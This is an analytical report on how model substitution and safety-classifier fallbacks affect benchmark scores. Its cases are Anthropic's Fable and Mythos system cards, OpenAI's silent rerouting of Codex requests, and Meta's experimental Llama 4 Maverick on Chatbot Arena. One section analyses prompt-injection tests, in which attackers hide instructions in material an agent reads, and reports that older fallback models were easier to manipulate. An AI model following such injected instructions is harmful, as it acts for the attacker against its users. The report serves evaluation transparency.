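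The original release, used as the control in the July comparison, scored 43.6% on APEX-Agents and used 1.37 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per run. In June, Mercor had announced a score of 45.0% and about 924,000 tokens per run for the same release. Both pages list 246 of 480 tasks as solved. Mercor may have rerun the test or changed how it counts. The 1.4-point difference is well within the margin of error, but it is larger than the change the July comparison was meant to measure.

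The July result would have been far worse if Mercor had counted blocked tasks as failures. Fable 5 still handled about 26% of the Observability tasks by itself, according to the estimate in the table. If it solved 69.7% of those, as in June, its Observability score would have been about 18% under the stricter rule, not 50.3%. Two testers who count blocked tasks differently could therefore report very different drops after the same classifier change.

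Anthropic has also relaxed a classifier without renaming the model. It reports that it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses. Repeating the GPQA Diamond test after that change would probably give a higher strict score than the 55.56% Vals AI recorded in June, even though the model's scientific knowledge would be the same.

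### Codex requests that an older model answered

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company rated as having high cybersecurity capability. When automated monitors classified traffic as risky, they sent it to the older GPT-5.2.

On February 12 a subscriber posted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different (*Ask HN*, 2026). The subscriber had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but a log line in the post shows that the response came from gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The subscriber described the switch as silent. Although this is one person's experience, the log line is direct evidence of which model answered.

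OpenAI had documented this rerouting in several places, some clearer than others. The system card, dated February 5, mentions "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" without naming that model. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), now says that some requests may go automatically to GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have edited the post since, so the current wording does not prove that users could read this on launch day. When OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified security users, it warned developers that their work "may be impacted by these mitigations", but few people would take that to mean a different model might answer.

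OpenAI documented the rerouting, at least in general terms, before all its products displayed notices of it. *Cyber Safety*, an undated OpenAI help page, states that only the latest alpha version of the command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting, and that other versions would follow within days. On OpenAI's community forum, in a thread also called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted the company as planning to add notices to all its Codex products. For a period, then, OpenAI rerouted requests without notifying most users, who could find out only by inspecting the logs.

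OpenAI also applied many of its checks to whole accounts, and planned to move to checks on individual requests later. Account-level checks are worse for benchmarking because a score could depend on what the account had done before. An evaluator who ran a cybersecurity test on Monday could have had an account flagged, and GPT-5.2 might then have answered an ordinary coding benchmark on Tuesday.

The scores in OpenAI's launch table suggest how much a result could change if every request for GPT-5.3-Codex were rerouted to GPT-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.2%, a gap of about 15 points that an evaluator would probably notice. On SWE-Bench Pro, the scores were 56.8% and 55.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from the usual variation between runs. On cybersecurity challenges, the scores were 77.6% and 67.7%, and someone with a flagged account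 would be unlikely to reproduce the higher figure.

The forum thread also quotes a different rule for the API, under which requests from an account with suspended access would return an error labelled cyber_policy. An error is less convenient for a customer than an answer from GPT-5.2, but an evaluator can count errors.

### Faults that nobody intended

The system behind a model name can also change by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic published a technical account of three overlapping faults that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This fault affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The other two disrupted how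 the model selects its next word, and one of these occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong kind of server, later ones from the same user were likely to go there too. Two evaluators running the same benchmark on the same afternoon could therefore have had consistently different results, and repeating the test from one account might only have reproduced the wrong score. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

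The harness can change too. Goldman notes that Anthropic faced complaints earlier in 2026 over unannounced changes to Claude Code, which developers blamed for worse performance. If an evaluator uses Claude Code as the harness, such a change can shift a score even when the model and its classifiers stay the same.

### What has to stand beside the name

A score for a hosted model needs a date and a description of how the company served the model during the test. Mercor's July result, for example, could be labeled "Claude Fable 5, after the July 1 re-release, with blocked requests going to Opus 4.8". The description should also cover the interface and, because of cases like the February rerouting, the account's status, including whether it had verified access for security work.

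Claude Fable 5 kept the same name when its cybersecurity classifier changed on July 1, so a tester could use the date of a run to work out which classifier had been in place. Because a service can change under the same name, anyone comparing a new model with an older one should test both in the same period. If a table lists a rival's August score beside Fable 5's 65.5% from June, the Fable 5 score comes from a service that customers could no longer buy in August.

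Even an evaluator who had recorded the date, interface, account and returned model name for every request on June 10 would have needed Anthropic to identify the answers it had deliberately weakened.

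## Anthropic's own runs of outside benchmarks, 2026

When Anthropic runs a benchmark on its own model, it knows which version it tested, whether the classifiers were on and which requests went to another model. Everyone else depends on what it publishes. Its system cards for Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September cover dozens of tests that other organisations built. For most scores, a careful reader can work out which model produced them, but the explanation is sometimes many pages from the score, and the two cards contradict each other in a few places.

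### Which model the June scores belong to

Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 card that it had tested Mythos 5 to show the underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to show what the public would get. The summary table has a separate column for each model. Of its 26 rows, 15 have a score only for Mythos 5, seven only for Fable 5, and four for both. According to a note under the table, Fable 5's scores include the fallback to Opus 4.8.

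Which model has a score largely depends on who ran the test. Outside organisations such as Artificial Analysis, Surge AI and the automation company Zapier ran at least six of the seven tests that have only a Fable 5 score. Most of the scores that exist only for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's own runs, including those for nearly all the science and medicine tests, where the classifiers would have intervened most. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5. The score is correctly labelled, but an API customer with the fallback off would have got a score closer to Vals AI's strict score of 55.56%.

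Outsiders could do little to check the Mythos 5 scores. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, noted that no independent evaluations of the model were available at launch. Anthropic does credit one physics score to Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 80.3% | 80% | Opus 4.8 took over |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts |
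| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 84–93% | No score | The classifiers block this kind of task |
| FigQA (figures in biology papers), no tools | 88.9% | Lower, but no figure given | The classifiers flagged biology images |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 59.0% | No score | Does not apply |

The Terminal-Bench entry is the most informative, because Anthropic reported the fallback rate beside the score, so readers can estimate how much the counting rule affected the result. Fable 5 finished just ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness. If Anthropic had counted every blocked attempt as a failure, Fable 5 would have scored between 63.4% and 79.1%, behind GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.8 solved the blocked tasks at its usual rate of 82.7%, Fable 5's score under that rule would have been about 67%.

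The fallback also seems to have lowered Fable 5's score by more than Opus 4.8's general ability would suggest. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole test, so handing it a representative 20.9% of attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. Fable 5 actually scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Perhaps the blocked tasks were unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or perhaps a model does worse when it takes over halfway through. The extra drop could also be due to chance, since each score comes from only a few hundred attempts.

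For FigQA, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 and blamed the biology classifiers, but it gave no score for Fable 5. A biologist deciding whether to buy Fable 5 would have found that score more useful than the one for Mythos 5. A smaller complication is that the Opus 4.8 scores in the ProgramBench comparison came from a near-final snapshot rather than the released model, which Anthropic disclosed in a footnote.

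### Wrong labels and later corrections

Two days after the launch, Anthropic corrected charts that had shown Fable 5's results on three benchmarks under the name Mythos. The benchmarks were FrontierCode and CursorBench, which both measure coding, and Zapier's AutomationBench. Cursor had measured the CursorBench scores itself, so in that case Anthropic published an outside result under the wrong model name.

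This was a labelling error, not model substitution, but it would have misled readers in the same way. Readers of the original AutomationBench chart would have concluded that the unrestricted model scored 17.4%, when that score belonged to the version with classifiers. Anthropic recorded the correction in a changelog at the front of the card, but anyone who had copied the charts on June 9 would have had to return to the card to find it.

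A second round of corrections, on June 25, concerned BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet made a grading change it described when it ran the published tests. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, because if they had followed the description and got a different score, they could have blamed the harness, the model or chance.

The September card also differs from Anthropic's June account of how Mythos 5 was run on OfficeQA, a test on historical US Treasury documents. In June, Anthropic reported scores of 79% on the full test and 67.1% on its harder subset, with the safeguard classifiers on. In September, it gave the same two scores but stated that Mythos 5 had run without those safeguards. If the scores come from the same runs, at least one description is wrong. The safeguards probably had very little effect on the scores, because questions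 about Treasury tables rarely look dangerous.

ProgramBench is harder to interpret. The September card lists a score of 86.3% for Fable 5, but the ProgramBench section does not explain how the model could have a score when it had none in June. Anthropic may have run the weights without classifiers, it may have narrowed the classifiers since June, or Opus 4.8 may have produced much of the output. The score doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it lies within the June ranges for both Mythos 5 (84–93%) and Opus 4.8 (79–88%).

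Scores can change more for reasons unrelated to a second model. On GDP.pdf without tools, Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the grading criteria in June, while Fable 5, which has the same weights, met 82.7% according to the September card. Classifiers would probably lower a score, so the likely cause is a change in Anthropic's harness or grading. In September, the company used its own Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader instead of the Google model that Surge AI uses. It also substituted a Claude grader on DRACO, a test of research reports by the search company Perplexity, and warned that the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models.

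### Two scores for one set of weights

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners. The two have identical weights, so a benchmark that runs both measures fairly directly how much the safeguards reduce performance.

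Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 on Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, using Claude Code as the harness, and reported scores of 60.9% and 55.8% respectively. A footnote on the launch page, which the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the difference to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test before it had finished improving the safeguards. If so, the version released to customers may score slightly higher than 55.8%.

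The footnote leaves open whether the blocked tasks scored zero or went to another model. The answer is in the system card, in a chart caption for a different benchmark, 18 pages after the Terminal-Bench scores. Blocked tasks scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 and, for Fable 5, on AutomationBench. In all other cases, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. The 55.8% score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore includes results from more than one model.

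The fallback rate implied by the 5.1-point gap depends on the rule. If every blocked task had scored zero, a fallback rate of about 8% would have produced the gap, assuming that Mythos 5.1 solves blocked tasks as often as any others. When a second model finishes the work, the gap equals the fallback rate multiplied by the number of points that model trails Mythos 5.1 by on the affected tasks. If it trailed by 20 points, about a quarter of attempts must have fallen back, and if it trailed by 40, about an eighth.

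paddo argues that the safeguards were firing on work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, since Anthropic's description of the 66 tasks mentions biology, physics, formal proofs and computer graphics chips. But that is a list of what the test emphasises, and Artificial Analysis's description of the same benchmark includes security. Some of the interventions may have been exactly what Anthropic intended. The footnote does concede that the classifiers were imprecise, so there were presumably false alarms as well, but the total score can't show how many.

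### Is the gap larger than chance?

Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, which is roughly how far it would typically move by chance if someone repeated the test. Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 made 990. The published errors match the usual formula for n independent attempts with pass rate p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard errors are 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.1, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points. The gap is about twice that. If the two configurations were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from almost zero to about ten points.

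The attempts are not independent, because both configurations tried the same 66 tasks many times. A task that is hard for one is hard for the other, so chance variation in the gap on these tasks is smaller than the formula assumes. The result is less reliable for predicting performance on other tasks, because the whole gap could come from a few tasks that happened to trigger the classifier. There is also a known reason to expect Fable 5.1 to do worse, so the gap is probably real, but five points is not a reliable estimate of how much the safeguards lower scores in general.

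By the same calculation, Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is less impressive. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, 3.5 points behind Fable 5.1, or about one and a half standard errors. Mythos 5.1 led Opus 5 by a much clearer 8.6 points. A customer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the two models on general sale, has weaker evidence of a difference than the weights Fable 5.1 shares with Mythos 5.1 would suggest.

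Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were also close to those on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The leaderboard listed Opus 5 at 51.8% and Fable 5 at 44.5%, and Anthropic's own runs gave 52.3% and 42.0%. The differences are within the expected noise, and Anthropic's score for Fable 5 was lower than the leaderboard's. In June, Anthropic measured 83% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the organisation that maintains the leaderboard got 81% with the same harness. These comparisons show no sign that Anthropic's setup raised its own models' scores or lowered a rival's.

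### Comparing models under different rules

A new model can look better than an older one partly because the classifiers interfere less. When it launched Opus 5 in the summer, Anthropic reported FrontierBench scores of 43.3% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Fable 5's score is blended, which leaves some doubt about how much of the almost ten-point lead comes from better weights.

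On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 led by about the same margin, 52.3% to 42.0%. Anthropic also reported a score of 45% for the version of the older model without Fable 5's safeguards, so the safeguards account for roughly three of the ten points, and Opus 5 would still have led by about seven without them. The split could be quite different on FrontierBench, because it depends on how many tasks trigger the classifiers and how well Opus 4.8 does on those tasks.

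The AutomationBench scores in September's summary table, 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 17.1% for Fable 5, are not strictly comparable. Fable 5 got zero for blocked tasks, but under the rule in the caption, a fallback model completed them for Fable 5.1. The effect is probably small. Even if the classifiers had blocked 10% of Fable 5's tasks, using Opus 4.8 as the fallback would have added less than two points, since it solved 15.5% of the benchmark in June. Most of the 14-point improvement must have another cause.

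The caption also conflicts with the June card, which said that Fable 5's scores in its summary table, including 17.4% on AutomationBench, reflected the fallback to Opus 4.8. Zapier ran that test. If it kept the API's default setting, Fable 5 ran without the fallback, and the June card was wrong about that score.

The September summary table is also less clear than June's because it combines Fable and Mythos in a single column and gives separate scores only for Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, for example, the combined column for the older pair shows 57.8%, while Mythos 5 had scored 59.0% in June. The lower score could be due to fallback answers, a new run or chance. Readers have to check the individual sections to see which configuration Anthropic tested, and some sections describe it much better than others. The OfficeQA section states that Fable 5.1 ran on the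 public API with its safeguards on, and names Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models for biology and cybersecurity.

A fallback rate can be confusing unless the vendor says what it counted. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, the fallback model, Opus 5, completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes, but under 1% of all turns. Someone who saw only the 72% figure would think that Opus 5 did most of the work. Its role might seem negligible from the share of turns alone, although a single turn can decide whether a program works. The fallback model can keep control of a conversation for long in the public API, but it evidently didn't in this test.

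That run also used an internal endpoint with Opus 5 as the only fallback model, whereas customers get Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. It therefore measured neither the weights alone nor the product on sale. Anthropic sensibly recommended using the scores only to compare ways of organising the agents.

Anthropic stated in both cards that another model answered blocked requests, so none of these cases is a hidden fallback. In the best cases, it also reported beside the score how often this happened. The weaker cases belong to the middle category, where the substitution is documented but the result doesn't show it.

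### Safety scores that measured the fallback model

A fallback can distort a safety test even more than a test of ability, because safety tests contain the material that classifiers are built to detect. In a prompt injection test, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task, and the evaluator counts how often the agent follows it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic included the fallback in all these tests and reported how often the fallback occurred. The security company Gray Swan ran its own benchmark and supplied the automated attacker for the coding and computer-use tests.

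The results below are from runs without Anthropic's additional protections against prompt injection:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Successful attacks overall | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 23% | 5 of 7,124 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, original attacker | 95% | 9.26% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | 56.87% | 0 of 2,826 |
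| Computer use | 10% | 2 of 2,800 | 1 |
| Web browsing | about 16% | 29 of 1,100 | 8 |

The card lists the 9.26% in the second row under Fable 5.1, but it almost entirely measures Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 5, which answered all its own requests, had an attack success rate of only 0.3% with thinking on. A reader who skipped the text would conclude that Sonnet 5 was about 30 times more resistant to attack than Fable 5.1. Anthropic explains the substitution directly below the table.

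Fable 5.1 may not be immune, despite the zeros in the last column. With no successes in 369 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.8%. More importantly, the classifiers filtered the requests that reached Fable 5.1 and may have removed the ones hardest to resist. A fair comparison would require running Fable 5.1 without classifiers on the same requests that went to Opus 4.8.

The fallback's effect varied by test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often against the fallback model (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%). In the web browsing test, fallback models handled about a sixth of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a fallback and 0.9% of attempts without one. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack in the browsing test succeeded.

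paddo's summary of the post states that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests but not of the others, in which 13 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. The broader criticism still has some force. The classifiers remove the requests that look most dangerous from the newest model and give them to an older one, which in some settings is easier to manipulate.

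Anthropic's alignment assessment, which checks for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse, mostly tested Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards. When Anthropic added the fallback models to imitate Fable 5.1 as customers use it, the combination scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic added that answers from these older models would not necessarily be as useful to someone with bad intentions, so a lower alignment score doesn't automatically mean more danger.

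At the June launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. The September result shows why that reasoning is incomplete for a product that contains more than one model. The difference was slight, but in the opposite direction from what most people would expect of an added safeguard.

The labels on some of the other safety results can also mislead. In a test of conversations about elections, the table's row for Mythos 5.1 lists a score of 88% on Anthropic's own app, where that model is not generally available. The caption explains that the score came from Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, an outside tester, found that earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, because the API had started turning it on by default.

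Outsiders may find it harder to distinguish the models in future. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as a security measure. This makes the results more like what customers experience, but outside groups may not be able to check how the weights behave on blocked requests. The public would then depend on Anthropic's own tests of that behavior.

### How Google, OpenAI and Meta describe their runs

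Google's methodology document for Gemini 3.5 Flash shows who ran each test and which model Google requested, but a reader would also need to know whether any safeguard could have passed the request to another model.

OpenAI described its February rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 as a feature of the product, which does not establish whether it was active during the launch benchmarks. OpenAI did not state a fallback rate, but the cybersecurity scores, 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2, allow an indirect check. If GPT-5.2 performed at its usual level on any rerouted tasks, it can have answered at most about 70% of the benchmark, even if GPT-5.3-Codex got everything else right. The true share was probably far lower and may have been zero.

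Meta reported a score of 68.3% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic reported 75.4%. According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had rerun Opus 5 on the August version of the tasks, with further fixes to the setup and grading, and warned that the new scores were not comparable with those from earlier versions. If Meta used an older version or copied an older score, that could explain the seven-point gap without any model substitution.

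Comparisons between companies are also uncertain in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's models ran with their standard classifiers and fallbacks. Anthropic understood that rival models ran on their public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The gap is large enough that Fable 5.1 probably does resist attacks better. But Gemini may have run without additional safeguards, and of the two figures, only Fable 5.1's comes with a fallback rate.

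## Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025: a special version on a public leaderboard

A vendor can influence which version of a model gets scored even when an outside organisation runs the test. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and advertised it with a rating from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. A different version had earned that rating and placed second. When the leaderboard's operators tested the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd.

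### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and has since been renamed LMArena and then Arena. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Voters don't have to check whether an answer is correct, so a pleasant manner can also win votes.

A simple average of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a positive strength π, and the chance that model i beats model j is

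P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The published rating R is a logarithm of that strength, scaled so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles against each other. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's share to about 64%, while a 20-point lead raises it to only about 53%, which a user would hardly notice. But many models have similar ratings, so 20 points can be worth several places.

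### What Meta announced

Meta introduced Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, in its April 5 launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The post's evidence for Maverick included "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Elo is the rating system the leaderboard originally used.)

In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the second place as Maverick's own, then added a correction after noticing the words "experimental chat version". Since a specialist missed them at first, many other readers probably missed them too. The leaderboard entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta also described the tested model as a Maverick optimised for "conversationality".

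So Meta did disclose the special version beside the score, but the wording was inadequate. "Experimental" often just means an early edition of a product, so a reader could reasonably have expected the downloadable model to behave much the same way.

Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen in the Arena battles. Nathan Lambert, the researcher on open models who later criticised Anthropic's covert safeguard, called Meta's chart of Arena ratings "fake" and objected that Meta had not released the model behind its main marketing claim. But the version with the higher rating was not necessarily the better model for work. Lambert preferred the released version, and in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, he describes it as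 "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, and the Arena version's character as "juvenile".

### The leaderboard's response, and Meta's

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 battle results so that people could see what voters had preferred, and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

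Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version was in 32nd place on the leaderboard by April 11. According to AiNews, three older models ranked above it: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Arena bears part of the blame. It later told critics that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. According to VentureBeat, the experimental Maverick was not publicly available, yet Arena listed it under a name that strongly suggested it was unusual.

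According to AiNews, a Meta spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the entry was a "chat optimized version we experimented with" that also did well on the leaderboard. The statement confirms that the two versions differed but does not explain why Meta chose the chat-optimized one for its launch claims.

Meta's better-known denial concerned a different accusation, made in an unverified post on a Chinese-language forum. The post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim of training on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services whose software was not yet working properly. One user, for instance, had measured a score of 16% on a test of 225 coding tasks,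 well below comparable older models.

Faulty hosting is a plausible reason for some of those complaints, but it cannot be the main explanation for the gap on Arena, because Meta said it had optimised the higher-rated version for chat. The denial about training on test sets does not address the use of that version, since a company can avoid training on the questions and still submit a model that its customers cannot get.

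### How private testing can inflate a rating

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how the large vendors used Arena. The paper combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 vendors between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

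Arena lets vendors test unreleased models anonymously. To count these private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts may not be exact, but Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

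The objection to private testing is that a vendor can try many variants and publish only the best score. A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and some estimates are too high by luck. Suppose that a vendor submits two identical models whose true rating is 1300, and that each one's measured rating is equally likely to be 1290 or 1310. The better of the two shows 1310 unless both were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published rating is therefore

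¾ × 1310 + ¼ × 1290 = 1305.

The vendor has gained five points without improving the model. With three identical models, the gain is 7.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, which is realistic for a model with few votes, the best of ten scores is about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Selecting the best score violates the Bradley-Terry method's assumption that the recorded battles are an unbiased sample of what each model can do.

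Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point gap was noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a vendor that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. The larger model's two versions were 38 points apart, a little more than twice the standard error estimated from the published intervals. Voters probably did prefer one version to the other, though a single pair is weak evidence.

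### How large is the effect?

Arena calculated that a vendor testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points. It accused Singh and colleagues of claiming a boost of more than 100 points based on a simulation in which they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the rating formula gives a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among 50 identical models would then be about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure.

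The paper's simulation is less convincing. According to the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so they cannot both describe the same simulation. Both spreads are also too large to come from chance alone after a few thousand votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from variants that voters actually prefer.

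The disagreement is therefore partly about whether choosing a better variant counts as inflation. Arena thinks helping vendors find their best model is useful, which is reasonable if the vendor releases that model. Arena's users then get the improvement they voted for, though the model might not be better at anything else.

Arena also argued that any boost a score gets from luck disappears as new votes arrive. If 3,000 test votes overstate a rating by 14 points, another 3,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about seven, and 27,000 reduce it to less than two. But vendors advertise their ratings on launch day, when the error is largest. At the time, Arena announced a rating once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing.

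Singh and colleagues called the practice an undisclosed policy, and Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Willison (2024) quoted the rule on anonymous testing in April of that year, so it was publicly known that private tests took place. The quoted rule did not make clear that a vendor could test many variants at once, and Arena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future. Arena also said that any vendor could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This permission is of limited use to a small laboratory that has only one model to submit or doesn't know that it can submit more.

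### The data that vendors collect

Each privately tested variant also gives the vendor prompts from real visitors. In Cohere's experiment, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts help a vendor prepare for later battles because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much this might help, the team trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra data did not improve the model generally.

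The experiment supports the claim that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting better at other things, which fits what happened with Maverick. It does not prove that a vendor could double its win rate among human voters because, as Arena objected, ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and is not the live leaderboard.

Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The available version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

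### Substitution or selection

Before the Llama 4 launch, Meta tested many private variants and used the rating of an unreleased version to promote Maverick. The first is selection and the second is model substitution, and either can occur without the other. If Meta had released the experimental version, its rating of 1417 might have been a few points too high, but people could have used the model that earned it. The substitution would have been just as serious if Meta had tested only that version and then released a different one.

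Selection by luck is also too small an effect to explain the result. The identical Aya models were five places apart and the two different Aya versions were ten places apart, but the two Mavericks were 30 places apart. This comparison is rough because places are not equally spaced across a leaderboard, but most of the fall probably reflects a real difference in how voters reacted to the two models.

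There is no proof that the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27 private variants. Some of them may have been versions of Scout or other models, and Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' final scores. Meta had ample opportunity to select among variants, but the count doesn't reveal how it chose its entry.

Meta stated beside the rating that it had tested an experimental version, though not clearly enough. But it did not publish the scores of the private variants, so a reader who saw the 1417 rating could not tell how many other attempts Meta had made.

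### LeCun's account

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation in a Financial Times interview in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* presents the second statement as a direct quotation and includes the purpose, "to give better results".

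Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, a summary of another news report, describes these as different versions of Maverick and Scout. If that is right, the problem went beyond Arena. A launch table could have combined one version's coding score with another's science score, and no single Meta model would have achieved every score in the column. Unless Meta disclosed the versions somewhere, this would be hidden substitution, unlike the Arena entry.

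LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, after open disagreements with Meta's new AI leadership. The reports do not identify the benchmarks or versions involved. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", which suggests that people inside Meta took the matter seriously.

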